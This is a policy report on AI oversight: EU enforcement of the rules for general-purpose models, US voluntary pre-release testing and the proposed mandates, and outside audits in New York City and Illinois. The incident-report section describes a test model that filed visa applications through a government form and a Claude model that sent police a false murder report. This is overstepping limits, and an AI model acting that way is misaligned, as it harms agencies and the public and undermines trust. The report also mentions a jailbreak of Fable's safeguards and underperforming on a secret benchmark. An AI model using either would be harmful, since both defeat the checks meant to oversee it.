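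A test environment would let officials repeat a company's tests and compare the results, so a company that exaggerated its model's safety would run a real risk of being caught. It would help less with the letter's other example, because testing a finished model can't show how much compute was used to train it. The power to inspect infrastructure covers the machines that host the model, which may not be the ones that trained it. A test environment also wouldn't uncover an incident that a company had not disclosed.

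The AI Office needs information from people who know what happened, so it has opened a channel where employees, contractors and others who work with providers can make reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Companies that build products on another developer's model can also complain about that developer, but they have to identify themselves. Members of the public can't use the general complaints tool to report a breach of the rules for general-purpose models.

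Staffing may limit the Commission more than its legal powers do. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*. They have to read the answers from more than 30 companies, run the dialogues and prepare evaluations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the planned staffing and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, so it has a reason to ask for more staff, but the Digital Omnibus also calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent technical experts.

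### Small and open-source developers

Some duties apply to models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. A model with 7 billion parameters reaches that threshold after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, that much compute cost about $70,000 in 2024, which a small start-up can afford.

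According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary of its training data. It does not have to run safety evaluations or report incidents. This is modest work for a company that keeps good records. The summary may be the hardest part for a company that collected its data carelessly or would rather not reveal where the data came from.

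Even these duties don't apply to most companies that adapt an existing model. The Commission considers a company that fine-tunes someone else's model to be a provider only in exceptional cases. Its guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the fine-tuning would have to use more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be a huge project for a small firm.

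Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other businesses, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. They lose the exemption if their model has systemic risk. IEU Monitoring (2024) reported that the first draft of the Code promised exemptions for open-source providers and simpler ways for small firms to comply.

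The systemic-risk duties work poorly for models with downloadable weights. A developer can't monitor copies that run on other people's computers, so it may never hear of an incident it is supposed to report. The Commission's strongest power, ordering a recall, also has little effect on these models, because it can stop new downloads from the developer but can't delete copies people already have. Preventing harm from these models therefore depends almost entirely on the tests the developer runs before release.

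### The delay of the high-risk rules

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which it defines by what they do rather than how much compute went into them. One group includes software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The other consists of AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep records, assess whether the systems conform to the rules, and monitor them after sale.

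Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The enforcement powers over general-purpose models started on time.

The delay happened mainly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust, for example, but leaves the details of how a company can demonstrate this to the standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. Without one, each company would have had to interpret the requirements itself and hope that the authorities in up to 27 countries agreed. Many of those authorities were not ready either. The Omnibus acknowledges that these delays had already made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

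Postponement was probably better than enforcing rules that nobody could interpret, but it gives companies another 16 months to launch hiring or credit software that may never have to comply. A type of system that is on the market before the rules apply can generally stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

The Omnibus also removed some of the standard forms that would have made companies' reports comparable. The Commission can no longer impose a template for providers' plans for monitoring their systems after sale. It must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first rules apply.

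Before using certain high-risk systems, some deployers will still have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and send the results to a national authority on an official form. The Commission published a draft of the form in November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. It also invited deployers to test it, which might reveal confusing questions before the law requires anyone to answer them.

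The standards could be late again. The Commission originally proposed tying the length of the delay to when the standards were ready, but the final law sets fixed dates. If the standards bodies miss those dates too, the EU will have to amend the Act a second time or apply the rules without the standards.

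## Government testing before release in the United States

No US law requires a company to let the federal government test an AI model before release. Five of the largest developers allow it voluntarily, under agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second voluntary scheme, for models with strong hacking abilities. Ten days later his administration made Anthropic withdraw two models, one of which had reportedly just passed government testing.

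### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let government evaluators test a model before the public can use it and study it again after release, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains. (NIST is the standards agency that houses CAISI.)

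CAISI tests for abilities that matter to national security. Developers often give it versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done what the tester asked. Staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use questions that would be dangerous to publish.

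By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is about two a month if they all followed the first agreements. NIST says the results give the government a clearer picture of what AI can do and how the United States compares with other countries, and let companies make "voluntary product improvements". The announcement sets no pass mark, names none of the models, and doesn't commit CAISI to publishing its findings. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the evaluations led a company to change anything.

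### Executive Order 14409

The White House became more interested in testing after Anthropic built Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software flaws very quickly and that the company at first kept from the public. By May 2026 the administration, which had promised to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

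Trump put off signing an order that month because he worried that it would make American companies lose their lead over China. The draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* applies to "covered frontier models". It directs several agencies to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how well a model must do on it to count as covered. The order sets no compute threshold, so a model's cost does not affect whether it is covered. A model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

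Keeping the benchmark secret makes it hard for developers to train a model to do badly on it, but it also means they have to ask the government whether a model is covered. The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up this system.

A developer that takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", meaning the organisations that get a model early. This can be much earlier than 30 days before public release, which is the timing some summaries give. If a company plans to give banks and utilities a model on 1 September and the public on 1 November, the government's 30 days begin on 2 August. The government also helps to choose the partners.

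Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, secured a voluntary order because he feared "regulatory capture", in which regulation ends up serving the biggest companies, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the voluntary approach in a statement that TechTarget quotes. Section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under the order, so they kept every power that Congress had already given them, including export controls.

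### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5 itself to a smaller group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. According to a source cited in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, officials told Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June to roll back both models because of a national security threat that they didn't describe. By 5.30 p.m. the Commerce Department had sent a letter imposing export controls.

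The directive required Anthropic to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to UPI's *Anthropic employees in D.C. to meet with White House officials*. That included foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality.

The source quoted in Daily Sabah also said Anthropic had finished testing Fable with the government and received approval to deploy it. If so, approval under the voluntary system protected the company for three days.

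Accounts differ on why the government restricted Mythos and Fable. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. It also quotes Sacks, who said the administration acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was less than cooperative about fixing the jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic said its staff had met officials every day since the government first raised the problem.

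CAISI often tests models without their safeguards, and the jailbreak would be hard to find that way. These tests measure what a model can do, but not how easily somebody can defeat the safeguards on the version that customers use. Evaluators would have to attack that version too.

The Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on social media that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. Such approval is hard to distinguish from the preclearance that section 3(c) disclaims.

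Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for "future models", according to Lutnick's letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The letter as quoted sets no penalty for breaking these commitments, but there is little need for one because the department could reimpose the controls.

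The episode may have harmed the whole industry. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments and companies could conclude that depending on American AI was unsafe.

### Requests and contracts

In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed and delayed the full public launch. Gold reports that the company said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". According to Reuters, its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

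Before the order existed, the government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos because it thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to support it, according to a press report cited in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint.

A company can more easily refuse a request with no legal force when it doesn't need anything from the government. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all received $200 million defence contracts in July 2025, according to Defense One (2026). In February 2026 Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to remove certain safeguards. Amodei said that officials had also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act, the law Biden used to require compute reports. In a statement quoted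 in Nextgov's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology*, he pointed out that officials were threatening to label the company a danger while treating its model as essential.

That dispute is weak evidence that contracts pushed companies into testing, because the government wanted Anthropic to have fewer safeguards and the company had agreed to CAISI's tests long before. It does show how much pressure the government can put on a developer without a new law, and that Anthropic was willing to lose business over a disagreement. By late April the White House was looking for a way around its own supply-chain label so that agencies could use Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026).

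The prospect of legislation also puts pressure on developers. In July 2026, even though no testing bill was close to passing, the law firm King & Spalding suggested in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that developers might start planning for a period of federal access before each launch.

### The White House Accord

By September several AI executives were asking for regulation, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Trump responded on 14 September by asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

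On 29 September he instead signed a one-page accord with the heads of six companies. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists them as Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors would receive the reports.

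The accord is voluntary and does not include government tests. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia did, but they were not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May.

Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The accord includes only a suggestion that it may make sense to turn them into law "over time". A company could drop its auditor without breaking any rule, though doing so would be embarrassing.

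The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs had already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A statute would reduce the antitrust risk, because companies that obey a common legal limit don't need to agree on one among themselves.

### The demand for incident reports

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, made up of senior officials including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the White House's new term for AI. The group's main job is to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, but within a week it was also dealing with Anthropic.

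Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August, and another in May. Officials processed none of them, and the model didn't compromise the department's systems, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. A Claude model also sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder.

More than two months passed before Anthropic told the police about the false murder report. Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* describes this as concealment. But Polish radio station RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* dates the discovery of the incidents to the end of September. If that includes the murder report, Anthropic was unaware of what its model had done for most of the two months.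 That would be a failure of monitoring, and a duty to report known incidents wouldn't have prevented it.

The Super Intelligence Force responded on 10 October that notifying the authorities and repairing the damage "is not optional" and is a national security duty. Clayton demanded immediate and full transparency from Anthropic. The Force also told companies to cooperate with federal and state police, and warned that the administration would not tolerate late reports.

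The statement had no evident legal basis, although TRT Haber treats it as the industry's first binding instruction. A presidential task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one. UA.News and RMF24 found no penalty in the statement, and UA.News adds that it named no way to check compliance. The demand also lacked details a company would need to follow it consistently, such as a definition of an incident. "Immediately" could mean an hour or a week, whereas the EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days.

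No federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model, according to a Reuters explainer carried by CNA in September. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but Anthropic wasn't yet listed in October. State data breach laws apply when personal information leaks, and nobody reported a leak in this case. Prosecutors could try to use fraud statutes, but they would have to argue that the company knowingly or recklessly allowed the misconduct. California requires frontier developers to file reports, but those go to the state.

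A company that ignored the statement would therefore risk angering the government more than it would risk a fine. That risk has been serious since June, and it falls unevenly on companies because officials can cut off a contractor or stop a model at will while leaving a favoured company alone.

### Proposals for a real mandate

Several proposals would replace this arrangement with a legal duty. They differ most in whether the government can stop a release and what happens if the testers run out of time. Making companies wait for late tests would penalize them for the government's slowness, but letting them release anyway would make testing a formality if the agency lacked the staff to finish on time.

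OpenAI's own plan, published in June 2026, would require new models to pass a check before release, rely on private assessors, and hold developers liable for severe harm with no blanket exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a marked-up critique, objects that the check would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, because there are only about five frontier labs. It considers liability the hardest part, because liability would give the other duties their force and the plan states it only as a principle.

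Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July, would require a company to give the NSA a model's weights and the software needed to run them at least 21 days before release. The NSA could then offer guidance, but the company could ignore it and release the model. King & Spalding call this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime, and note that the bill doesn't specify what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days. The company could presumably go ahead, since the bill doesn't make release depend on finishing the test.

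A company that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day that the model was available, after a seven-day warning. For comparison, take a company with $5 billion in revenue over three years, the level at which the FRONTIER Act classes a developer as very large:

$5 billion ÷ 1,096 days ≈ $4.6 million a day

The minimum fine is about 2 per cent of that. A court could impose more, but a company with a very profitable model might treat the minimum fine as a cost of doing business.

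Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler go further in their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and the company would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government misses its deadline, the company can release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. No other bill addresses the problem as clearly, but this provision makes the NSA's staffing as important as its legal powers. Gottheimer thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to fill the gap.

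Reviews under the FRONTIER Act would instead mainly cover companies' practices. In the version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess how the biggest developers manage catastrophic risk. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN.

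The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, which closes a gap in BIS's 2024 proposal. But officials could not lower that threshold, only raise it. According to Anthropic's 4 December account, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less compute than the threshold, so the bill would not cover models like them. The bill also treats a risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use that test to justify a great deal of danger.

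Trahan released an outline of a revised version on 19 November. The revision would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, whereas the July version would have blocked new state duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the revision would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards.

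Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The bill would require approval before an advanced model is released, according to Transformer. Under such a rule, a slow regulator would delay the release unless the law made an exception.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and is probably the proposal that three House members outlined in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Transformer reports that it would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government block dangerous models, and make developers liable when their models harm third parties without being instructed to. Evaluators inside a company can start before a model is finished, so a short testing deadline before release would matter less. Most of the draft's measures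 would take effect after 18 months.

| Proposal | Who tests | Can the government block a release? | If the tester is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 (in force) | Federal agencies | Not under the order | The company can release |
| OpenAI's plan | Private assessors, with a gate that relies on CAISI | The gate is meant to hold back a release | The gate loses force |
| Secure AI Act | NSA | No | Not specified |
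| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes, until the company follows its recommendations | The company can release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed private bodies in the July version | Yes, if the model is dangerous | No rule published |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes, through required approval | Release waits, barring an exception |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Unclear |

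None of these bills had become law by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau and colleagues put their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities are enough to pass a bill in the House but well short of the two-thirds needed in both chambers to override a veto. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so a mandate probably needs either his consent or many Republican votes. Senator Maria Cantwell, who may return as chair of the Commerce Committee, has proposed testing by both government and independent experts, with audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

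### Why large developers ask for mandatory testing

OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models as early as 2023, according to CSIS. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed independent testing, with government authority to block unsafe models. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

One explanation is that the executives believe what they say about the danger. AP reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. Somebody who believes that still has a reason to keep up with competitors, because slowing down alone gives competitors the lead without making the world much safer. Schiff calls this a collective action problem. A legal duty solves it by making every company wait. Anthropic's willingness to accept a delay also gives this explanation some support.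 It postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

The other explanation is that testing hurts rivals more. The five companies with CAISI agreements already know how to give the government a model securely and how to answer its questions. A newcomer would have to learn both, and a 30-day wait is harder on a start-up with one product than on a company that can keep selling its older models. Sacks had this in mind when he kept the June order voluntary.

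The effect on start-ups depends on the bill. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to publish a safety framework would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, so it would do little to keep start-ups out. The Secure AI Act covers models based on what they can do, so it could apply to a small company with one very capable model.

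Apart from any effect on their rivals, the companies also have a selfish reason to want a statute. One with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would be easier to plan around than what happened in June, when Anthropic lost access to its best models in an afternoon and OpenAI let officials decide who could use its next one. Altman's complaint fits this motive well, because he accepted the testing but objected to how the government chose customers.

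Amodei's proposal to give the government a veto over his company's launches is better evidence of real concern than support for testing alone would be. A company that wanted only an advantage would have little reason to offer that veto, especially a few months after officials had pulled two of its models. The proposal is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the government has already shown that it can stop a release without the new law. Testing is also mild compared with the permanent ban on superintelligent AI that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want, which would end the work these companies exist to do.

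## Required outside audits in New York City, Illinois and California

A government that doubts a company's own account and lacks the staff to check it can require the company to hire an outside auditor. New York City has required this since July 2023 for software that screens job applicants. Illinois will require it from 2028 for the largest AI developers. California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one.

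### New York City's Local Law 144

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. After two rounds of public comment and two delays, the city became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law applies to deployers, meaning employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to help decide whom to hire or promote. Most of them rent the tool from a vendor, and the law does not cover vendors.

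Every year the employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by race and sex, and must publish the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool at least 10 days in advance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The auditor can't have helped develop the tool, can't work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, and can't have a direct financial interest in either.

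An employer that breaks Local Law 144 faces a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law doesn't ban tools that do badly in an audit. The city instead relied on publicity, expecting applicants to avoid employers with biased tools and employers to choose better tools as a result.

### The impact ratio

Auditors measure bias with the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

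impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor calculates it by sex, by race and for combinations of the two. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants, with these results:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 112 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black men | 100 | 28 | 28% | 0.93 |
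| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |

Federal regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. In this example, the ratio is 0.89 for women as a whole and 0.83 for Black applicants as a whole. Both pass, so the problem appears only when the auditor looks at sex and race in combination.

The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This makes statistical sense because one extra selection in a group of 10 raises its selection rate by 10 percentage points, but it also leaves the smallest minorities with the least information.

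The ratio doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list demographic coverage and data reliability among the problems they had building software to run these audits.

### The search for published audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether an ordinary applicant could find the audits. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers, along with their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked what the students found and discarded documents that only looked like bias audits. Consumer Reports then emailed the employers to ask about any audits the students might have missed, and found two more.

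Of the 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice to applicants. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. Eleven employers had published both.

The true rate of compliance may be somewhat higher, because the students didn't apply for any jobs and so couldn't see notices that employers emailed to applicants. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, mostly for professional jobs, and other employers may behave differently.

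The students described the work as frustrating, and they often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. Finding an audit didn't help an applicant much, because the audits were mostly tables of numbers, and Wright and colleagues judged that none explained enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply.

### Why a missing audit proved nothing

An employer without a published audit wasn't necessarily breaking the law. It might not use a hiring tool, or it might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. It might also never have heard of the law, or have hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

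Most of the uncertainty comes from the city's definition of a covered tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, decided that a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score a weight of 40 per cent and each of two interviews 30 per cent therefore needs an audit, while one that rents the same tool but gives its score 30 per cent and each interview 35 per cent does not. Nobody outside the company can see these weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

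Employers used this discretion. Of the 26 that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

The city also has no central registry of audits. A registry would save people from searching hundreds of websites, but it wouldn't by itself show which employers should be in it. To show that, the city would have to require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. An employer that filed nothing would then clearly be in breach, and one that filed a false statement would be taking a much bigger risk than one that stays silent today.

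Employers may also have published only the good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then refused to publish the audit.

Such a refusal can make financial sense. A single violation that lasts all year costs at most:

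$1,500 × 365 = $547,500

A published ratio of 0.67, on the other hand, could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. Wright and colleagues couldn't prove that employers hid bad results. They found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, but the employer may have stopped using the tool.

### The city's enforcement

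In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The audit covered the law's first two years, from July 2023 to June 2025, and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. The city had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff made 12 test complaint calls, the city routed only three of them correctly.

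Two complaints in a city of over eight million people don't show that employers were obeying the law. Applicants often don't know that an AI tool has screened them, according to the comptroller's announcement (reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). Employers that ignored the law completely were also harder to catch than those that complied badly because, the announcement adds, the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

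The department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Better complaint handling and more careful reviews should catch employers who publish a defective audit or fail to give the required notice. These changes will do less about an employer that says the law doesn't cover its tool. The department wrote the narrow definition of a covered tool into its own rules, so it could try to widen it without waiting for the city council.

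### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

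The auditor checks whether the company complies with one section of the act. That section requires the company to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses in-house. It also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from relying on companies' own documents to independent verification.

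The auditor doesn't have to test the model. If a company's framework commits it to testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor can check that the company ran the test and acted on the result without repeating it. The audit also doesn't directly cover the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in a different section. The framework doesn't have to cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, such as most of the Claude models of 2026.

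The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the audit's outcome.

The company must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published. It can require the auditor to read the material on company premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions protect trade secrets and model security, but they could make it hard for an auditor to compare documents or keep evidence for a disputed finding.

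The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also list the staff involved, disclose conflicts of interest, explain the method, and include the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

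The company makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify them. It must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards. But the act gives the two state offices access only to a redacted report, even on request. An official who suspects that a redaction hides a serious failing would probably have to get the full text through a lawsuit.

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to National Law Review. For a developer with revenue of exactly $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's income. For one with revenue of $50 billion, even the higher figure is tiny:

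$3 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.006 per cent

The European Union could fine a company of that size up to 3 per cent, or 500 times as much. A large developer in Illinois is more likely to hire an auditor to avoid being known as the only company that refused than to avoid the fine.

Illinois has a better chance than New York City of noticing a missing audit. From January 2027, a large frontier developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. A company that doesn't file can be fined $1,000 a day, and the text from the Illinois General Assembly requires the emergency management agency to publish a list of companies that have filed. The state can compare this list with the audits it receives. A developer could still claim that none of its models exceeds 10^26 operations, and Illinois, like other governments,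 would have trouble checking. But only a handful of companies could plausibly make that claim, while thousands of New York employers might use hiring software.

### Why the duty survived in Illinois

New York State and California both dropped a requirement that developers hire outside evaluators from their 2025 frontier AI laws, which only require developers to disclose whether they used one. CSIS sees both cases as evidence that such provisions are fragile when the industry objects.

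OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill throughout, while TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits (Schweikert 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Legislators could therefore vote for the audit requirement without opposing the whole industry. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0.

The sponsors also made changes that the critics had asked for. They clarified who could be an auditor and what the audit had to include, added protections for proprietary information, delayed the start from 2027 to 2028, and made clear that private citizens can't sue under the act. The amendments addressed concerns raised by Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the nonprofit Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency.

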